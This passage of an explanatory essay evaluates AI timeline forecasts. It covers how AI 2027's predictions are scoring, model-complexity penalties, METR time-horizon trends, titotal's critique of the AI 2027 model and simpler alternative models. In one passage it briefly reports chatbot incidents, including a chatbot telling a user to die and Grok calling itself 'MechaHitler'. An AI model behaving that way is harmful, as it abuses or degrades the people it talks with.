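For some measures, even the scenario's speed is uncertain. In a central run of the group's original model, AI can complete coding tasks about three working weeks long 80% of the time by the end of 2026. In a run of the newer model that the group adjusted by hand to match *AI 2027*, those tasks are about a year long. An AI that could complete six-week tasks by then would be ahead of the scenario under the original model but far behind it under the newer one.

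### Authors who grade their own scenario

The *AI 2027* team had an interest in the result, and their grading required many judgments. Some of these made their scenario look worse. They chose the average that gave 65% over those that gave 75% and 84%, and they kept their original estimate of uplift as the standard even after deciding it was wrong. They also published the spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculation.

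They judged the story itself more generously, writing that most of its qualitative predictions were "on pace", but some of these were easy. They admitted that the description of how companies train a model was already true when the scenario came out. They counted the prediction about coding agents as right in spirit, although people hadn't used such agents in Slack or Teams especially often. In the scenario, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they thought the real lead was zero to two months. One reader asked which company they thought was leading, since different companies seemed to be ahead in different areas.

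It can be hard to judge whether a forecast has failed. One prediction in the scenario was that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excluded behavior that users had encouraged, but users had encouraged only some of Grok's behavior. The authors called the incident a potential counterexample and left the question open.

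By August, the forecasters had found a clearer miss. The scenario's "China Wakes Up" section describes the Chinese government bringing its AI projects together and giving priority to acquiring computing power. As far as they could tell, this hadn't happened. Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. They may have been right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure after its result contradicts their forecast.

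The pace also doesn't measure the accuracy of anyone's actual forecast. In a comment on *my ai predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors called *AI 2027* "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", which implies the author saw about an 80% chance of slower progress. A pace of 65% would then count slightly in favor of the author's forecast. To score that forecast, a grader would need the author's probabilities for each measure, but a scenario gives only one path.

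### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021 that describes AI progress year by year. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* called the 2021 predictions "shockingly accurate" and treated them as evidence that his team was well qualified. However, Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared in 2021.

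Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and readers mostly hear about those whose predictions turned out well. Suppose 100 people wrote scenarios. Ten had real insight and a 50% chance of looking accurate five years later, while the other 90 had a 5% chance of looking accurate by luck. About five insightful writers and four or five lucky ones would then look accurate. A scenario's success would raise the probability that its writer had insight from 10% to about 53%, which is good evidence but leaves luck almost as likely. If vague wording let 15% of the writers without insight look accurate, the probability of insight would fall to about 27%.

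*AI 2027* is less affected by selection bias. It became famous in 2025, before most of its predictions could be checked, so people would probably have heard about its failures too. Its record is therefore better evidence about Kokotajlo's judgment than that of a forecast people noticed only after it succeeded, even though its grades are less impressive.

Collections of many people's forecasts are more informative because they include the failed forecasts of little-known people. They also let readers compare a single scenario with other forecasts. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, for example, but so were most of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, so that miss gives little reason to trust Kokotajlo's team less than other forecasters. The team forecast revenue better than the survey respondents did. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company alone, which was more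 than the respondents' median for three companies combined, and both figures turned out too low. However, the team published a few months after the survey and had more recent revenue figures.

A scenario can test whether a forecaster understands how events lead to one another, which a survey of separate questions can't. *AI 2027* predicts that automated coding will speed up research, that faster research will produce better AI, and that governments will then react. If coding becomes fully automated and research hardly speeds up, that would count heavily against the scenario's reasoning, even if it had predicted the date of automated coding to the month.

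## Preferring simpler forecasting models

Kokotajlo's team published a computer model alongside *AI 2027* to show why 2027 was a plausible year for AI to overtake human programmers. Many timeline forecasts now come from models like this, which fit a curve to past progress and extend it. Adding adjustable parameters to such a model brings the curve closer to the past data but can make its predictions much worse.

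Suppose a quantity grows along a straight line, and a forecaster has twelve yearly measurements of it, each with a typical error of one unit. If the forecaster fits a straight line and extends it seven years past the last measurement, the prediction will typically be off by 1.1 units. If the forecaster adds a parameter that lets the line bend, the fit to the twelve points will be at least as good, since the line can still be straight, but the prediction for the same year will typically be off by 4.1 units. Adding another parameter to allow a second bend raises the typical error to 16 units. The extra parameters let the curve fit random errors in the measurements, which statisticians call overfitting, and the resulting mistake grows as the curve is extended further.

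### How much an extra parameter must improve the fit

A complexity penalty is a deduction from a model's fit for each extra adjustable part. The best known is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025), a paper on growth curves in biology, gives the formula as

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, meaning the probability (or density) that the model gives the data at its best-fitting settings. A lower BIC is better. With 12 data points, an extra parameter adds ln 12, or 2.48, to the BIC. To offset this, it has to raise ln *L* by half as much, which means multiplying the likelihood by √12, or about 3.5. In an ordinary curve fit, this requires cutting the sum of squared errors by about 19%. Even a parameter with no real effect will do this by chance more than one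 time in ten.

For small samples, *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* recommends the corrected Akaike criterion, which replaces the *k* ln *N* in the BIC with 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* − 1). A straight line has three parameters: its height, its slope and the size of the errors around it. With 12 data points, the corrected criterion favors adding a fourth only if it makes the data more than about 10.6 times as likely. A fourth parameter that makes the data five times as likely would therefore be accepted under the BIC but rejected under the corrected Akaike criterion.

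Description length measures complexity by how much someone would have to write down to send the data to a colleague, first stating the curve and then listing how far each point lies from it. A curve that fits better shortens the list but takes longer to state. Each parameter needs about half of log₂ *N* bits, or 1.8 bits for 12 points, and a 3.5-fold increase in likelihood shortens the list by the same amount. The threshold for adding a parameter is therefore the same as under the BIC. But the sender also has to state the formula itself, which the BIC doesn't count, so a formula with a special rule for the years after 2029 would need extra bits. How many depends on the language the two people have agreed to use.

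Bayesian model comparison penalizes an extra parameter without a separate penalty term, by averaging the likelihood over all the values the parameter might have had, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Suppose a forecaster thinks each doubling of AI's abilities could take anywhere from 20% less to 20% more time than the one before, with every value equally likely. If the data fit well only within a 4-point part of that 40-point range, the average likelihood is about a tenth of the maximum. The model's maximum likelihood must then be about ten times the likelihood of a model without the parameter for the two to score equally. If the forecaster had allowed only an 8-point range that included those 4 points, it would need to be about twice as high.

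If the data fit equally well at every value of a parameter, the average fit equals the best fit and there is no penalty. The BIC would still penalize the model for that parameter. This difference affects AI forecasts because some of their most important parameters describe developments that had barely begun when the data were collected.

All of these calculations assume that the errors are independent. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compared several curves on 5,699 daily Bitcoin prices. A stack of three S-shaped curves beat a simple power law by almost 2,500 BIC points, despite having eight more parameters. But successive daily prices share much of their error, so a flexible curve can exaggerate its advantage by following slow drifts that are only noise. Measurements of AI may have the same problem, because companies build new models from earlier ones and testers score them all on the same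 tasks. Twelve AI systems may therefore supply less information than twelve independent measurements.

### Seven doublings of the time horizon

METR's time horizons are the most widely used data for AI timelines. Suppose the best AI system completes 16-hour tasks half the time, and a forecaster thinks some milestone requires 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. METR (2026) published several doubling times in January, each calculated from a different set of AI systems.

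| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours | Same, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The choice of starting year more than doubles the wait, which is a larger effect than the statistical uncertainty within one data window. For the full series, METR estimated a doubling time of 162 to 223 days with the previous version of its test, so seven doublings would take 3.1 to 4.3 years. Newer data haven't changed the estimates much. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to April 2026, shows METR's doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

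A forecaster could let the curve change slope at whatever date fits best. That adds two parameters, the date and the new slope, so under the BIC with 12 points the likelihood has to rise twelvefold to justify them. Passing that test would show that growth sped up, but not that the new rate will last. Kokotajlo suspects it won't, and in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) he attributes much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), which companies began to scale up rapidly in 2024. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the computing power for training, companies can't keep scaling it up so quickly. If he is right, the long-run rate is the better guide to future growth, even though the recent rate fits the recent data.

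The shape of the curve also affects the forecast. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with steady exponential growth and changed nothing else, his date for fully automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. With steady growth at the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the date was 2030. Suppose an accelerating curve makes 12 data points twice as likely as a steady one does. After the BIC penalty, the steady curve is favored by 1.7 to 1, so someone who began with equal confidence in both should still give the accelerating curve a 37% chance. Using only the steady curve would ignore a plausible alternative that changes the forecast by years.

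Simplicity has a clearer advantage when there are data to test it. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve showing how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its original method gave each system's curve its own steepness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tested a version in which every system has the same steepness, so 20 systems need 21 numbers instead of 40. The simpler version did better on 11 of 12 measures based on proper scoring rules. An earlier analysis by Barry found that it also better predicted results left out of the fitting. But these tests concern which tasks an AI system can complete, not how fast the next systems will improve.

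*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the data from METR's original study and concluded that a plateau was plausible. Such a curve looks almost exponential until about its midpoint, so early data provide very little information about its ceiling. The AI systems that AI Futures Project added to its data in spring 2026 continued the fast trend. These additions rule out an early plateau, but a later plateau fits the data as well as it did before.

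### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

The *AI 2027* model forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's time horizons. In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal went through the model's code and equations in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

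The forecasters gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the total time for all future doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, and past that date the formula produces meaningless complex numbers. The calculation of that date doesn't use the starting horizon, so, as titotal pointed out, AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks today would reach trillion-year tasks by the same date. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

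The 10% figure has a large effect. The infinity comes after 56 months at 8% and after 30 months at 15%. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, while the caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave 15%.

Another problem with the model was its multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier was set at about 1.1 for 2025, but running the model backward gave about 0.6 for 2022. This implies that AI assistance made AI research more than 60% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated a gain of only 3–30%. With the multiplier included, the accelerating curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

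titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points to show how little the measurements constrain forecasts. Both curves passed close to the points, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about why it might be right. Each curve gives two dates for a superhuman coder, because Jurkovic thought such a coder needed an 80% time horizon of 1.5 months and Lifland thought it needed 10 years.

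| Story | Date with Jurkovic's requirement | Date with Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The accelerating curve from *AI 2027*, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
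| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these stories, and some of them fit only if the reader accepts a reason to ignore the early points. The mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder. The other stories remain possible, and their dates run from the end of 2026 to never.

### The reply and the rebuilt model

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal $500. The strange multiplier was due to a programming error. The program used 3.06 halfway between the 2025 value of 1.1 and a superhuman coder's 8.5, but Lifland had meant to use 1.87. Correcting this moved the median date nine months later. Together, the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the group itself moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to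 November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

With the error fixed, the accelerating curve fitted past data well and the exponential curve fitted it worse. The forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, because they hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing it. That comparison would have revealed the error.

They defended the accelerating curve with an argument from METR's own paper. An AI that can do any task expert humans can, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these will improve at many long tasks at once. titotal thought the opposite more likely, because AI systems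 learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. His estimates of how much easier successive doublings become implied that doubling time falls by 7% per doubling between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and by 30% between weeks and years. In the old formula, the horizon becomes infinite in 64 months at 7% and in 15 months at 30%.

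The forecasters also had a fair answer to the nanosecond example. They think the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. AI Futures Project responded to the complaint that the model was too complicated by saying that it would otherwise have to adjust by intuition for the factors a simpler model leaves out, and that writing them into the model lets other people check them. titotal's criticism shows the benefit of this, since the programming error could be found only because the model was written out.

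In December 2025, AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model. With median settings, it predicted the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. The group attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that point, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to counting the computing power that experiments need, and one to new parameter estimates. It said changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence about AI had.

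### Eight parameters instead of 33

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, built in about 15 hours. His model has eight parameters, and he counted 33 in the AI Futures model. He also wanted to avoid relying on time horizons. In the AI Futures model, changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

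Kwa's model has two equations. The first gives *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

*C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of AI software. *E* is the value of *C* × *S* at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises. The second equation gives the growth of software efficiency:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

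*L* is the human workforce. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor at *f* = 50% and a hundred times as much at 99%. More labor improves the software, which raises *f* again. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and a higher β means further improvements are harder to find.

Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks requires *C* × *S* to grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*), and he put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. The required growth is therefore between about 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold, which would take 2.7 to 7.5 years if *C* × *S* kept growing 13-fold a year.

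| | AI Futures model, December 2025 | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Uses time horizons | Yes | No |
| AI eventually does all the work | Yes | No, its share only approaches 100% |
| Treats choosing good research directions as a separate skill | Yes | No |
| Milestone | Fully automated coding | 99% of AI research and development automated |
| Median | 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings, late 2030 with Lifland's | 2032 |

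The milestones differ, so the medians are not directly comparable. Still, Kwa concluded that the AI Futures results hold up fairly well in a simpler model. His results depend mainly on β and *v*, and the median falls after 2036 only when β and 1/*v* are both high.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa took many of his assumptions from other timeline models and from asking around. The count of eight assumptions also understates the model's complexity, because two of them are forecasts of the workforce and of computing power, and each contains several numbers, such as the year when growth slows. METR also notes that testing the model on earlier data is probably not feasible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. The smaller model is easier to understand and criticize, but nobody has shown that it predicts better.

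In August 2026, AI Futures Project published an even simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when AI can replace all of a company's programmers. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

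If the current speed-up is only 1.04, his rough lower bound, the date moves to 2030. If it is 4, the average estimate from Anthropic's staff, the date is September 2027. Changing the final speed-up from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. This makes the speed-up a better basis for a forecast than the time horizon, for which Jurkovic's and Lifland's requirements were more than six doublings apart. But these speed-ups are largely opinions, whereas METR's time horizons are measurements.

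Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, company revenue and this method all gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before he settled on his speed-up estimates.

### A baseline that ignores what AI can do

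Some simple models use no information about AI's abilities. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed semi-informative priors, which extend Laplace's rule. That rule treats each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI. It implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a new research field. Davidson instead chose a first-year chance by looking at other ambitious research goals and technologies.

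If the first-year chance is 1/*k* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

m / (k − 1 + n + m).

With a first-year chance of success of 1 in 300 and 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. This result depends on both the first-year chance and the starting date.

| First-year chance | Chance in the next ten years, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
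|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but hardly at all when the first-year chance is low, because someone who begins by thinking AGI is very hard learns little from another 56 failed years. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which comes from comparing AGI with other technologies, and a critic could reasonably make that comparison differently.

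Davidson also considered counting research effort instead of years. If the next ten years bring as much AI research as the previous 70, they count as 70 more trials, and the probability rises from 2.6% to 16%. The formula has the same number of parameters in both cases, so a complexity penalty gives no reason to prefer either one.

These figures are a useful minimum, and higher forecasts need justification. Someone who gives 60% to AGI within ten years needs evidence that AI research is now in an unusual position. There is plenty of such evidence, including what language models can do, but the baseline leaves it all out and would have given almost the same forecast if AI had made no progress since 1956.

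### One wrong input in Bio Anchors

Another family of models uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations per second that the brain performs. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict that it would arrive in the late 2020s. AI Futures Project thinks these early predictions have held up well compared with what most people would have said at the time. But the models gave dates up to 30 years apart because their inputs differed.

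Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, was much more elaborate. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, then forecast when that much would be available. Better software lets a developer get the same result with less computing power, so she converted expected software improvements into extra computing power. Her median date was 2050.

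An error in the assumed rate of software progress affects every later year of such a forecast. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times as much effective computing power (hardware and software improvements multiplied together) as today's systems use, and hardware growth supplies a 2.5-fold increase each year. AGI then arrives in about 20 years if software efficiency improves by 30% a year, but in about 11 if it triples each year. A more careful estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't correct an error in the software rate.

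Something similar happened to a model Davidson later built on the same foundation. It predicted AGI around 2040, but computing power and software improved faster than he had assumed. According to AI Futures Project, correcting those inputs without changing the model's structure moves the median to about 2030, a decade earlier.

A complexity penalty would not have revealed this, because it depends on the number of parameters, not on whether their values are right. A better safeguard is to try several values of each input and report how far the predicted date moves. That is how METR identified β and *v* as the numbers to investigate in Kwa's model.

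### When the past cannot fix the parameter

The best argument against preferring simple models is that AI may change how fast AI improves. If AI systems take over much of the research, past growth rates will no longer apply, and a forecaster needs a parameter for the strength of that feedback. Data from before 2025 can't determine that parameter, because there was almost no feedback to measure.

Leaving out the feedback parameter still amounts to a specific assumption about the future. A plain exponential curve assumes either that feedback will be negligible or that something else, such as slower growth in computing power, will cancel it out. Old data give that assumption as little support as they give any other value of the parameter.

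The BIC is misleading here. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that feedback will be weak, putting a milestone ten years away, or strong, putting it five years away. Both possibilities fit 12 past data points equally well. The BIC penalizes the model that includes feedback for its extra parameter and favors the model without it by 3.5 to 1, so the forecaster would be 78% confident in the ten-year date even though the data contain no evidence against feedback. Bayesian averaging correctly keeps the odds even, so the forecast stays spread over both dates.

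Speculative parameters can still distort a forecast that uses Bayesian averaging. If past data can't determine a parameter, the forecast depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand, however many simulations the computer runs. The final forecast should therefore reflect the parameter's full plausible range. The *AI 2027* model gave its 10% acceleration no uncertainty, which made the result look much firmer than the reasons behind it. In the AI Futures model, the ease of successive doublings alone can move the date by two decades, and the forecast should show this.

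A forecasting model can also be too simple. AI Futures Project describes a forecast that extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation uses only two numbers and fits recent years well, but growth in every earlier technology industry eventually leveled off. Kokotajlo gives the forecast some weight because AI might be able to do every kind of work, but that possibility can't be inferred from the revenue figures.

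Forecasters can limit how far they trust an extrapolation with a rule of thumb that AI Futures Project uses: a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's full series goes back to 2019, so by late 2026 a forecaster could extend the long-run rate for about seven more years, but the rate seen since 2024 for less than three. Seven doublings would fit within either limit, but a forecast for 2045 goes beyond both, so it needs some other argument.

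In 2026, it became easier to test whether forecasting models need a feedback parameter. The November estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic was far above what Lifland and colleagues had expected in August, but a model without feedback could not have predicted it. If later measurements confirm the estimate, they will justify including the parameter and begin to narrow the range of its plausible values.
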